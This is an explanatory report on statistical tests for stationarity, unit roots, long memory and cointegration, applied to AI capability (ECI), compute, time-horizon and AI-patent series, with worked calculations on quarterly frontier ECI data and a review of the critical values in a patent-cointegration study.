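# Statistical tests for stationarity and long memory in AI capability and compute trends

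## AI trend series and the question of whether shocks last

Stationarity tests and long-memory tests are statistical procedures for judging how long a disturbance to a series of measurements lasts. Econometricians use them on series such as output, prices and exchange rates. The same question matters for AI because most forecasts of AI progress fit a line to past measurements of capability or computing resources and extend it. The measurements never fall exactly on the line, and the usefulness of the forecast depends on whether the gaps close quickly, slowly or not at all.

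Suppose a new AI model lands well above the trend. If such gaps close over time, a forecast for 2030 made before the release still stands, but if they persist, the whole path has moved up and every later milestone comes sooner. Few published forecasts of AI progress test whether these gaps close or persist. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that the field draws on a narrow set of methods, and they name econometricians among the people it should bring in.

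### What forecasters extrapolate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each data point is one system, placed at its publication date. Many of the figures are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) presents them as estimates from the AI literature, and Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles them, marks entries in its own tables as "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

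Compute figures span such a wide range that a linear scale hides most of them. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4 (July 2025) at a speculative 5.0 × 10²⁶. On a linear axis tall enough for Grok 4, GPT-3 sits less than a thousandth of the way up. Base-10 logarithms turn the three figures into 23.5, 25.3 and 26.7. More importantly for the statistics, they turn growth by a constant factor each year into a constant yearly addition, which plots as a straight line, and they make a 20% error the same size on the chart in 2026 as in 2020.

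Hardware series track some of the causes of that growth. Each data point gives a chip's launch date and either its performance (operations per second) or its price-performance (operations per second per dollar). Compute-centric models, as Sarma and colleagues call them, extrapolate trends in processing power and hardware investment to estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what the systems can do. It is a single score per model, which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

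score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a slope, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original paper there were 1,324 scores, for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, because other models link the tests to one another. One data point is one model's capability at its release date.

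The units are arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) exactly 150. Forecasters do not take logarithms of ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), so each equal step in the index already corresponds to multiplying the length of task a model can handle by roughly the same factor.

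METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled about 170 software and research tasks, which take a person anything from a second to around 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them, ran each model about eight times per task and fitted the curve

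p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where t is the human time for the task, β sets the steepness and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, h came to 59 minutes. One data point is one model's horizon at its release date. Horizons go on a log scale for the same reason as compute. GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, and on a plain axis marked in hours the early models would all lie on the floor.

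AI patent counts come at regular intervals, since each is the number of patents that an office or database classes as AI in a given year or quarter. Compute, hardware, ECI and time-horizon data instead arrive whenever someone releases a chip or a model. Forecasters often reduce these releases to a frontier series, the best value reached so far at each date, which can never fall.

### Shocks, autocorrelation and stationarity

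A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at successive dates. A shock is the part of a new value that cannot be predicted from the trend or earlier values. An unexpectedly effective training method causes a positive shock to a capability series, and a postponed release causes a negative one.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own values a fixed number of periods earlier. If quarters above the trend line tend to follow other quarters above it, the departures from the line have a positive autocorrelation at a gap of one quarter.

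A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. A measure that keeps rising is not stationary, because its mean rises. The important difference among such series is how they can be made stationary. Some need only a fixed trend line subtracted, while others become stationary only after differencing, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous period.

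### Two models of the same trend

The trend-stationary model is

y(t) = a + bt + e(t).

Here y(t) is the value in period t, a the starting level, b the growth per period and e(t) a shock that averages zero. The random walk with drift is

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t).

Each value is the previous value plus a constant step b plus a shock. Without shocks, the two equations give the same line. In the table, that line starts at 150 and rises by 3 points a quarter, and a single shock of +5 occurs in quarter 2.

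| Quarter | No shock | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| 2 | 156 | 161 | 161 |
| 3 | 159 | 159 | 164 |
| 4 | 162 | 162 | 167 |
| 5 | 165 | 165 | 170 |

In the trend-stationary model, the expected value for quarter 3 depends only on the date, so the 5-point gain disappears. A frontier series cannot fall, so it would stay at 161 for a quarter and then rejoin the trend line. In the random walk, quarter 3 builds on quarter 2, so the 5 points remain in every later value. At 3 points a quarter, a lasting 5-point gain means the series reaches each later threshold five months earlier.

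Repeated substitution shows where the difference comes from. Replace y(t−1) in the random walk with y(t−2) + b + e(t−1), carry on back to the start, and the result is

y(t) = y(0) + bt + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t).

A random walk with drift, y(t) = b + y(t−1) + e(t), is a straight line plus the sum of every shock so far. If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of its departure from the line is tσ² after t periods, whereas in the trend-stationary model it is σ² at all dates. The random walk therefore tends to drift further from its line over time. Subtracting the line does not make the series stationary, but its changes, b + e(t), are stationary. Econometricians call such a series difference-stationary and say it has a unit root, because the coefficient on y(t−1) is one.

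Real departures from the trend line seldom vanish within one quarter, and the trend-stationary model does not require them to. If half of each departure carries over to the next quarter, the shock of 5 points shrinks to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6, and has nearly gone after a year. If nine tenths carries over, 3.3 points remain after a year and 0.6 after five years, but the series still returns to its line. The shock lasts permanently only if the carry-over is exactly one, which is hard to distinguish from nine tenths with a few years of quarterly data.

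### Order of integration

The order of integration, d, is the number of times a statistician must difference a series to make it stationary with short memory. At d = 0 the series needs no differencing, though it may need its trend line removed, and a shock fades quickly. At d = 1 the series needs one round of differencing, and a shock shifts its level permanently, as in the random walk with drift. At d = 2 the changes in the series behave like a random walk, so a shock permanently alters the rate of growth and its effect on the level keeps increasing. If an AI series had d = 2, a single breakthrough would make progress in every later year faster than it would otherwise have been.

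The order of integration can also be a fraction. If it is between 0 and 1, a shock eventually fades, but much more slowly than it would with a constant carry-over. A carry-over of one half removes half of the remaining departure every quarter, whereas with a fractional order the share removed shrinks over time. A low fraction in this range gives long memory, meaning that autocorrelation decays as a power of the time gap. If the order is between 1 and 2, shocks to the changes in the series fade in the same slow way.

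### Common practice

AI forecasters mostly fit their lines by least squares on calendar date, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of squared gaps between it and the data. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and reported a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to early 2025, which METR has since revised. Ho and colleagues estimated frontier growth at 0.55 of their capability units a year and extended the trend three years ahead, to October 2028. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits all eight by least squares on time, and none of them starts from the latest value and adds a step.

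This practice treats departures from the line as temporary. The forecast for a future date is the line's value on that date, regardless of where the latest model falls, and a surprising new result affects the forecast only through its effect on the slope when the line is refitted. Kwa and colleagues observed that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the newest models in their data, lay above the long-run trend, by a margin they found hard to distinguish from noise. A forecaster who extends the fitted line expects later models to fall back towards it, while one who uses a random walk with drift expects growth at the usual pace from the higher level.

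One episode in the ECI data looks like a return to trend. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models since September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI extends it to 170 on 1 January 2027. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 150.3, about 2 points below the line. By 11 December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1, level with the line. This is weak evidence that the series is trend-stationary, because Epoch AI fitted the line after both scores were known, and a random walk also repeatedly crosses a line fitted to it afterwards.

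### The worked series

One short series serves for every calculation from here on: the frontier ECI at the end of each quarter, from 2023 to mid-2026.

| Quarter end | Frontier ECI | Change | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 125.8 | – | GPT-4 |
| 2023 Q2 | 125.8 | 0.0 | GPT-4 |
| 2023 Q3 | 125.8 | 0.0 | GPT-4 |
| 2023 Q4 | 125.8 | 0.0 | GPT-4 |
| 2024 Q1 | 126.9 | 1.1 | Claude 3 Opus |
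| 2024 Q2 | 130.0 | 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2024 Q3 | 136.6 | 6.6 | o1-mini |
| 2024 Q4 | 142.7 | 6.1 | o1 |
| 2025 Q1 | 144.9 | 2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2025 Q2 | 148.0 | 3.1 | o3-pro |
| 2025 Q3 | 150.0 | 2.0 | GPT-5 |
| 2025 Q4 | 154.7 | 4.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 2026 Q1 | 157.9 | 3.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 2026 Q2 | 162.5 | 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 |

The values agree with the record-setting models in Epoch AI's mid-2026 analysis of how long each leader stayed in front. The four values for 2023 are identical because GPT-4 led for 352 days, by far the longest lead in the data. Models that took the lead and lost it within a quarter, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, do not appear. The o3-pro value is half a point above the 147.5 in Epoch AI's September edition.

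The last value needs more care because it comes from that later edition, and Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In the mid-2026 edition, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so it never held the record. In the September edition, it scored 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. The final step of the worked series is therefore 4.6 points, compared with 3.4 using only the mid-2026 edition and 3.9 using only the September edition.

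A least-squares line through the fourteen values rises by 3.1 points a quarter (own calculation, like the figures that follow). The series starts 6.2 points above that line, lies 5.1 below it in the first half of 2024 and ends 2.5 above it. Deviations from the line have an autocorrelation of about 0.57 from one quarter to the next. Shocks that take several quarters to fade would produce this pattern, as would a random walk with drift or a trend that became steeper during 2024.

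## Tests for a unit root and tests for stationarity

Econometricians use hypothesis tests to judge whether a series returns to its trend line or wanders away from it like a random walk. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the model that the analyst keeps unless the data contradict it. The analyst computes a statistic from the series and rejects the null at the 5% level if the statistic crosses a critical value, a threshold it would cross only 5% of the time if the null were true. Otherwise, the data are only compatible with the null, because a test cannot accept a null hypothesis, as Chang, Cheng and Yao (2020) point out in *Testing for unit roots based on sample autocovariances*.

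The null hypothesis is a unit root in the Dickey-Fuller test and its relatives, and stationarity in the KPSS test. Analysts often run one test of each kind to avoid treating a failure to reject the null as evidence that it is true.

### The Dickey-Fuller regression

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published their test in 1979. It rests on a single equation that contains both the trend-stationary model and the random walk with drift. Write ρ for the carry-over of a departure from one period to the next:

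y(t) − a − bt = ρ[y(t−1) − a − b(t−1)] + e(t).

Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides and collecting terms gives the regression that the analyst fits:

Δy(t) = c + βt + γy(t−1) + e(t), where γ = ρ − 1 and β = b(1 − ρ).

Here Δy(t) is the change since the previous period. If ρ is one, γ and β are both zero and only the constant remains, which makes the series a random walk with drift. If ρ is below one, γ is negative, so a series that was above its trend line in the previous period tends to rise by less than usual in the current one.

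The t-statistic is the least-squares estimate of γ divided by its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. A strongly negative value is evidence against a unit root.

In an ordinary regression on a long sample, the t-statistic falls below −1.65 in 5% of cases when the true coefficient is zero. Under a unit root, this happens far more often. The regressor y(t−1) is the sum of all earlier shocks, and least squares fits the trend line to the path those shocks created. A random walk must lie above its fitted line in some stretches and below it in others, so it appears to return to the line even though nothing pulls it back. Estimates of γ are therefore negative on average when the true value is zero, which also lowers the t-statistics.

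No standard table covers this distribution, so statisticians simulate it. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, generated random walks by computer in sets of 25,000, at sample sizes from 18 to 500 observations, and ran the regression on each. The t-statistic that only 5% of the walks undercut is the 5% critical value. He then fitted the curve

critical value = β∞ + β₁/T + β₂/T²,

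where T is the number of observations in the regression and β∞ the value for an unlimited sample. In very long samples the 5% value is about −1.95 for a regression with neither constant nor trend, −2.86 with a constant and −3.41 with a constant and a trend. With 25 observations the trend version needs −3.60.

### The trend term and the added lags

Including the trend term changes the alternative to a unit root. Without it, the only alternative is a series that fluctuates around a fixed level, which no steadily rising measure does. An analyst who omits the trend when testing training compute or ECI will nearly always fail to reject a unit root, whether or not the series has one, because the regression cannot represent a return to a rising line. Including the term makes the critical value more demanding. Omitting it causes a second problem, since the usual critical values for the constant-only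 test assume a series without drift, and MacKinnon notes that the t-statistic follows a different distribution when drift is present.

The basic regression also assumes that the shocks e(t) are unrelated to one another. If a good quarter makes the next quarter's growth higher as well, the critical values no longer apply. To correct for this, the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test adds earlier changes, Δy(t−1), Δy(t−2) and so on, to the right-hand side until the remaining shocks look like white noise, meaning that none of them helps to predict another. With too few lags, the test's error rate is wrong. But each lag uses up one observation and adds a coefficient to estimate, so too many make the estimate of γ so imprecise that the test seldom rejects a unit root. Analysts usually choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients.

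### Phillips-Perron and DF-GLS

Peter Phillips and Pierre Perron proposed another way to handle autocorrelated shocks in 1988. They run the Dickey-Fuller regression without added lags, then adjust the t-statistic using an estimate of the shocks' long-run variance, which reflects both their size and their autocorrelations. The critical values stay the same. This method has fewer coefficients to estimate, but it needs a long sample to estimate the autocorrelations well. It also performs badly when increases tend to reverse in the next period, as happens in a series with measurement error.

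DF-GLS, which Graham Elliott, Thomas Rothenberg and James Stock introduced in 1996, changes how the analyst removes the trend. Ordinary detrending lets the fitted line follow the series as it wanders. DF-GLS instead estimates the line from the partial differences y(t) − ρ*·y(t−1), where ρ* = 1 − 13.5/T and T is the number of observations. It then subtracts the line from the original series and runs the Dickey-Fuller regression on the remainder, without a constant or trend. With 100 observations, ρ* is 0.865, a plausible value for a persistent series, and the test gains power. With nine observations, ρ* is −0.5, which would mean that any deviation above the line becomes a shortfall half as large in the next period, so the method has no sensible application to a series that short.

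### KPSS and its reversed null

Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin reversed the hypotheses in 1992. Their test, known by their initials, splits the series into a straight line, a stationary part and a random walk:

y(t) = a + bt + r(t) + e(t), with r(t) = r(t−1) + u(t).

The null is that the steps u(t) have zero variance, so that the random walk never moves and the series is trend-stationary. The analyst fits the line, takes the gaps between series and line, and keeps a running total S(t) of those gaps. If the series crosses its line often, the total stays small. If it strays for long stretches, the total builds up. The statistic is

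KPSS = [S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(T)²] / (T²s²),

where s² is the variance of the gaps, or their long-run variance if the analyst corrects for autocorrelation. Large values count against stationarity. With a trend in the model, the critical values for long samples are 0.119 at 10%, 0.146 at 5% and 0.216 at 1%.

Running a unit-root test and KPSS on the same series can end in four ways.

| Unit root | Stationarity (KPSS) | What the analyst may conclude |
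|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not rejected | Evidence for a trend-stationary series: forecast from the line |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Evidence for a difference-stationary series: forecast from the latest value |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The data do not discriminate, and both models stay in play |
| Rejected | Rejected | Neither simple model fits: long memory, a structural break or a poor choice of lags may be the cause |

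### The nine quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2026

Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress was about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Starting the worked series in mid-2024 keeps the sample within one growth rate, whereas the full fourteen quarters include a change of slope that can make tests falsely indicate a unit root. The mid-2024 start also slightly favours the straight line, because it was chosen by looking at the data.

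A least-squares line through the nine values rises by 3.7 points a quarter. The table shows the gap between each value and the line, and the running total of those gaps (own calculations, like all the ECI test results below).

| Quarter end | Frontier ECI | Gap from line | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q2 | 130.0 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 2024 Q3 | 136.6 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| 2024 Q4 | 142.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
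| 2025 Q1 | 144.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2025 Q2 | 148.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2025 Q3 | 150.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2025 Q4 | 154.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2026 Q1 | 157.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2026 Q2 | 162.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The squares of the running totals add up to 19.4. The variance of the gaps is 1.95, and dividing 19.4 by 81 × 1.95 gives a KPSS statistic of 0.123. That is below the 5% critical value of 0.146 and just above the 10% value of 0.119. Correcting for autocorrelation at one lag lowers the statistic to 0.103, so the test no longer rejects stationarity even at 10%. The critical values are derived for long samples, so a difference of a few thousandths is not meaningful with nine observations.

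For the Dickey-Fuller test, nine values yield eight changes.

| Version | Estimated ρ | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 0.91 | −1.41 |
| Constant and trend | 0.18 | −3.13 |
| Constant, trend and one lag | −0.36 | −3.05 |
| Constant and trend, last value 161.3 | 0.22 | −3.38 |

Without the trend term, the series looks almost exactly like a random walk, but when the term is included, less than a fifth of each departure from the trend seems to remain after a quarter. Adding the lag leaves seven observations to estimate four coefficients. ρ turns negative, but the t-statistic barely changes. The last row takes the final value from Epoch AI's mid-2026 edition. With that value, the KPSS statistic is 0.133 and the outcome is the same.

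None of these t-statistics reaches the 5% critical value. The special critical values prevent the mistake of using an ordinary t-table, whose threshold of about −2.0 for the second row would easily reject the unit root. For the trend version, the 5% critical value is −3.60 at 25 observations and −3.41 in an unlimited sample. The 10% value at 25 observations is −3.24. Neither null is therefore rejected at the 5% level, which puts the nine quarters in the row of the table where the data do not distinguish between a unit root and stationarity.

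### Why an estimate of 0.18 does not rule out 1

A carry-over of 0.18 looks very far from one. A random walk with drift, however, would typically produce an estimate about that low over so few quarters. Least squares estimates γ as a ratio. For a true random walk whose shocks have variance σ², the numerator averages −(T−2)σ²/2 and the denominator (T²−4)σ²/15 once the analyst has removed the trend from both. Dividing one average by the other gives a rough centre for the estimates:

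typical estimate of ρ ≈ 1 − 7.5/(T + 2).

With T = 8 this is 0.25. The ratio of two averages only approximates the average ratio, but it gives the scale of the bias. An estimate of 0.18 from eight observations is close to what we would expect under a unit root. With 100 observations the formula gives 0.93, and the same estimate would be overwhelming evidence against a unit root.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.26, so even an estimated carry-over of zero would have given a t-statistic of only −3.8. Extending MacKinnon's curve to eight observations, well below the smallest sample in his original experiments, gives a 5% critical value of roughly −4.2. The test could therefore easily have failed to reject a unit root even if the frontier had recovered from every shock within a single quarter, as in the simplest trend-stationary model.

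### Low power in short samples

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false. Cornwall, Chen and Sauley (2021), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning*, measured the power of several unit-root tests by simulating 20,000 stationary series at each of many values of ρ between 0.85 and 1. With 25 observations, power never exceeded 0.25. At ρ = 0.85, half of a shock disappears in a little over four periods, or about a year in quarterly data. Even with just over six years of such data, the tests would fail to reject a unit root at least three times in four. The simulated series had no constant or trend. Tests on AI progress must estimate both, which lowers power further.

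Longer samples make the tests more accurate, but the improvement is slow when carry-over is high. Cornwall and colleagues ran a larger exercise, applying nine tests to 75,000 series of 60 to 600 monthly observations. About half the series had a unit root, and the rest were stationary but close to having one, with ρ between 0.90 and 0.9999. ADF correctly classified 98% of the unit-root series but only 55% of the stationary ones. Phillips-Perron correctly classified 51% of the stationary series, and DF-GLS did no better than ADF across all the series.

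The KPSS test, whose null is stationarity, wrongly rejected that null for three quarters of the near misses in the same simulations. This happens because a slowly recovering series builds up large running totals, much as a random walk does. Failing to reject a unit root while rejecting stationarity counts as evidence for difference-stationarity, but this combination therefore also arises often when shocks fade slowly. The confusion does little harm to a forecast a few quarters ahead, but it matters over a decade, because a carry-over of 0.95 a quarter leaves only 13% of a shock after forty quarters.

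Part of the low power comes from the convention of testing at 5%, which limits false rejections of a unit root but often fails to reject one that isn't there. For regressions with neither constant nor trend, Cornwall and colleagues found that replacing the usual threshold of −1.95 with −1.03, a significance level of about 27%, would have produced the fewest errors overall. The higher threshold is best only if unit roots and stationary series with roots close to one are equally common and both errors are equally serious, but it shows how strongly the usual rule favours the unit root.

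Newer tests are more powerful but still need enough data. Cornwall and colleagues trained a machine-learning classifier on the results of many tests, and it was 17 percentage points more accurate than the best single test. Chang and colleagues devised a test with a stationary null that distinguishes a random walk from a stationary series close to one better than KPSS does, and tried it on samples of 80 observations or more. With quarterly data, 80 observations cover twenty years, whereas reliable ECI estimates begin in 2023.

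Power depends mainly on the calendar span of the data, because a longer span gives the series more chances to leave its trend line and return. Sampling more often does not make up for a short span. Nine quarters contain about 25 month-ends, but a quarterly carry-over of 0.18 is equivalent to a monthly one of 0.56, so the monthly series has more observations but a coefficient much closer to one.

### Near-observational equivalence

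Low power has a more basic cause than short data. The economists John Cochrane, in 1991, and Stephen Blough, in 1992, argued that in any finite sample some unit-root processes are practically indistinguishable from stationary ones. In the KPSS equation, for example, adding a random walk with very small steps to a trend-stationary series gives it a unit root, because the shocks never fade, but hardly changes its observed path.

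Over the nine quarters, the frontier deviates from its trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ECI points. Suppose the series also contained a random walk with steps of 0.1 points a quarter. After eight quarters, the random walk would typically have moved 0.3 points, which is too little to detect among deviations of 1.4 points. After ten years, it would typically have moved 0.6 points. The series would technically be difference-stationary, but a forecaster who treated it as trend-stationary would lose almost no accuracy.

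Blough concluded that a test that treats the two nearly identical processes alike must reject both about equally often. If it rejects every unit-root process at most 5% of the time, however small the process's random-walk part, it cannot reject a trend-stationary process much more than 5% of the time. Practical tests avoid this limit by restricting which processes they allow. An ADF regression with one lag assumes that the data do not come from a unit-root process that needs many lags to describe, such as the one in the example, and the test's power comes partly from that assumption.

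Conversely, a stationary process with a carry-over of 0.999 looks like a random walk in any sample that AI researchers will have for decades. A forecaster can learn more by estimating how much of a typical shock remains after one, five or ten years than by testing whether the carry-over is exactly one. Short samples make that estimate uncertain too, but the forecast then reflects the uncertainty, which a yes-or-no test result would hide.

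### AI patents, 1980 to 2018

Patent counts offer a longer record. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, used a worldwide database to count patent families, the sets of filings that protect one invention in several countries. They found 257,680 for AI itself, 50,733 for traditional robots and 7,626 for robots with AI functions. They left out 2019, the last year, because late filings make its count too low, which leaves 39 annual values.

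They applied ADF and KPSS to the logarithms of patent counts, split by the broad technical sections of the international classification. All six sections that they could test came out difference-stationary, with d = 1. The series for construction was too short to test. White noise best described the year-to-year changes in mechanical engineering, physics and electricity, so the log counts in these sections are random walks, and unusually fast growth in one year does not help predict growth in the next. The models for the other three sections (human necessities, transport and industrial operations, and new technologies) needed several extra terms for short-run patterns.

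If these results hold, a forecaster should start from the latest count instead of an old trend line. But Guidetti and colleagues report no test statistics, lag lengths or trend terms for this step, so a reader cannot tell whether the series missed the thresholds narrowly or by a wide margin. With 39 observations, ADF would often fail to reject a unit root in a slowly recovering series, and KPSS would often reject stationarity. The paper's break tests also find shifts in the growth of most series, many of them after 2010, and a trend that changes pace can look like a unit root in ADF and KPSS tests.

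### Cointegration between AI and robot patents

Two difference-stationary series are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary. Shocks to each series still have permanent effects, but any gap that opens between the two tends to close. If AI patents and AI-robot patents are cointegrated, a forecaster can expect the gap to narrow after one surges ahead of the other.

Robert Engle and Clive Granger's two-step procedure tests for cointegration. The analyst regresses one series on the other, then runs a Dickey-Fuller test on the residuals, the part of the first series that the regression leaves unexplained. The null hypothesis is that the residuals have a unit root, meaning the series are not cointegrated. The second step requires stricter critical values than a test on a single observed series because least squares makes the residuals as small as possible, which tends to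 make them look stationary. For two series, 39 observations and a constant, the critical values are about −4.20 at 1%, −3.50 at 5% and −3.16 at 10%.

Guidetti and colleagues report these statistics and mark the significant ones with stars. The next table compares the starred results for each patent office with the stricter values (own comparison).

| Patent office | Pair | Statistic | Published level | Level with stricter values |
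|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI, AI robots | −5.069 | 1% | 1% |
| Europe | AI, traditional robots | −4.537 | 1% | 1% |
| Europe | AI robots, traditional robots | −4.340 | 1% | 1% |
| Japan | AI, AI robots | −3.599 | 5% | 5% |
| China | AI robots, traditional robots | −3.503 | 1% | 5%, barely |
| United States | AI robots, traditional robots | −3.368 | 5% | 10% |
| All offices | AI robots, traditional robots | −3.111 | 5% | None |
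| South Korea | AI robots, traditional robots | −2.855 | 10% | None |
| Japan | AI robots, traditional robots | −2.720 | 10% | None |

One entry in the original table is inconsistent, since −3.503 has three stars but the stronger −3.599 has only two. Across all their tables, with a few exceptions, one star begins between −2.60 and −2.68, two stars between −2.965 and −2.981, and three between −3.66 and −3.75. These cut-offs match the ordinary Dickey-Fuller values for a single series with a constant, which suggests that the stars are not adjusted for the first regression. The effect is largest in the worldwide results by technical section. Ten of those results have stars, but only three are significant at 5% under the stricter values, and none at 1%.

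Even the stricter critical values may not fit exactly. MacKinnon warns that critical values for a regression without a trend term can mislead when the series have drift. The regression that Guidetti and colleagues set out has no trend term, and AI patent counts have risen steeply for decades. For every region except the United States, the regression includes extra variables for years with zero patents, which the standard values do not account for. The result can also depend on which series is the dependent variable, so MacKinnon recommends running the regression both ways when a statistic is close to its threshold, as China's −3.503 is.

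The evidence for a link between AI and AI-robot patents in China holds up despite these doubts. When Guidetti and colleagues group patents by the applicant's country instead of the patent office, the test statistic for China is −4.710, again beyond the 1% critical value. They find no cointegration among US applicants, and connect the difference to state coordination in China and market competition in the United States. However, the US result comes from tests that failed to reject the null hypothesis of no cointegration. With 39 annual observations, such tests would often miss a link in which deviations are corrected slowly, so the US figures are weak evidence that AI and robot patenting develop independently there.

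## How the series are built and what that does to the tests

Unit-root and stationarity tests suit data that have a value for every period, are observed without error, and have shocks that can go up or down. Annual patent counts come fairly close to this. ECI, time-horizon, compute and hardware series depart from it in several ways. Some of these departures make a series look more persistent than it is and others less, so no single correction covers them all. The calculations below on ECI, record series and METR's intervals are this report's own.

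### Records that never fall

A frontier series follows the rule

M(t) = max(M(t−1), x(t)),

where M(t) is the record after period t and x(t) the best model released in that period. Suppose the trend rises by 3 points a quarter and a company releases a model 9 points above it, through luck that no later model shares. Among the models themselves, the shock lasts one quarter. The record, however, stands until the trend catches up, so the gap between record and trend is 9 points, then 6, then 3, then zero. A Dickey-Fuller regression on the records would register a shock that took three quarters to fade.

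Suppose one model appears each quarter and is equally likely to score s points above the trend or s points below it, regardless of what came before. The models' departures from the trend then have no autocorrelation. But the departures of the record, the best score so far, have an autocorrelation of 0.27 if the trend rises by s points a quarter, and 0.43 if it rises half as fast. If the trend rises by 2s or more, every release matches or beats the record and the distortion disappears. Tracking only the record therefore matters most when progress is slow compared with the scatter among models. It makes the Dickey-Fuller test reject a unit root less often and the KPSS test reject stationarity more often.

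Negative shocks barely show in a frontier series, because a disappointing model leaves the record unchanged, as happened through 2023 while GPT-4 led. Three of the thirteen changes in the worked series are zero and none is negative. A random walk with normally distributed steps of the same average and spread would have fallen about once. The published critical values come from simulated walks that can fall, so they are only approximate for a short frontier series.

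The public record also omits models that companies use internally before release, or never release. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic examining how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times its earlier pace. Anthropic had previously reported 1.7, and the higher figure came from including unreleased models. The newsletter writer thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would support a different reading, a single jump at Claude Mythos with the usual growth before and after. In a stationarity analysis, the jump would count as one lasting shock and the faster pace as a change of trend. Choosing between them here depends on data that outsiders rarely see.

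### Uneven dates and filled-in days

The Dickey-Fuller regression treats releases as evenly spaced, so it uses a single coefficient for how much of a departure from the trend remains at the next release. The true share depends on the gap between releases. If half of every departure fades in six months, 89% remains after 30 days and 26% after 352 days, the length of GPT-4's lead. The regression also assumes the same trend growth between every pair of releases. At 15 ECI points a year, ordinary progress adds 1.2 points in 30 days and 14.5 in 352, and the regression treats the deviation from its fixed step as a shock. The extra variance makes it harder to detect a return to trend.

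Gaps can also reflect the evaluator's workload. METR asks readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the page still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways for its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated. The last column gives the likely effect on a unit-root or stationarity test, though the study was not designed for such tests.

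| Preparation | Data points | Consequence for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Each model that beats all earlier ones, on its release date | Uneven gaps, and luck that looks lasting |
| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Values can fall, and differences between companies add zigzags that resemble a return to trend |
| Daily maximum | The current record, repeated every day | Hundreds of values with no new information |
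| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, read off daily | Successive changes that are almost identical |

Epoch AI's conclusion that progress had sped up held under all four versions. Epoch AI interpolated because a burst of closely spaced releases otherwise looks like faster progress. This is sensible for comparing growth curves, but both daily versions cause problems in a test of whether shocks last.

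Carrying each of the nine quarter-end values from mid-2024 to mid-2026 forward until the next quarter end produces about 730 daily values but adds no new measurements. This filling moves the Dickey-Fuller t-statistic, with constant and trend, from −3.13 to about −3.3. The 5% critical value changes far more, from roughly −4.2 for eight changes to −3.42 for several hundred. As a result, the statistic goes from well short of the 5% threshold to nearly reaching it, and it passes the 10% value of −3.13.

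Even the small change in the statistic is an artefact of the filling. The filled series stays flat between jumps while the trend line rises steadily, so the series falls below the line before each jump and returns to it at the jump. In the regression, this return has the same effect as recovery from a negative shock.

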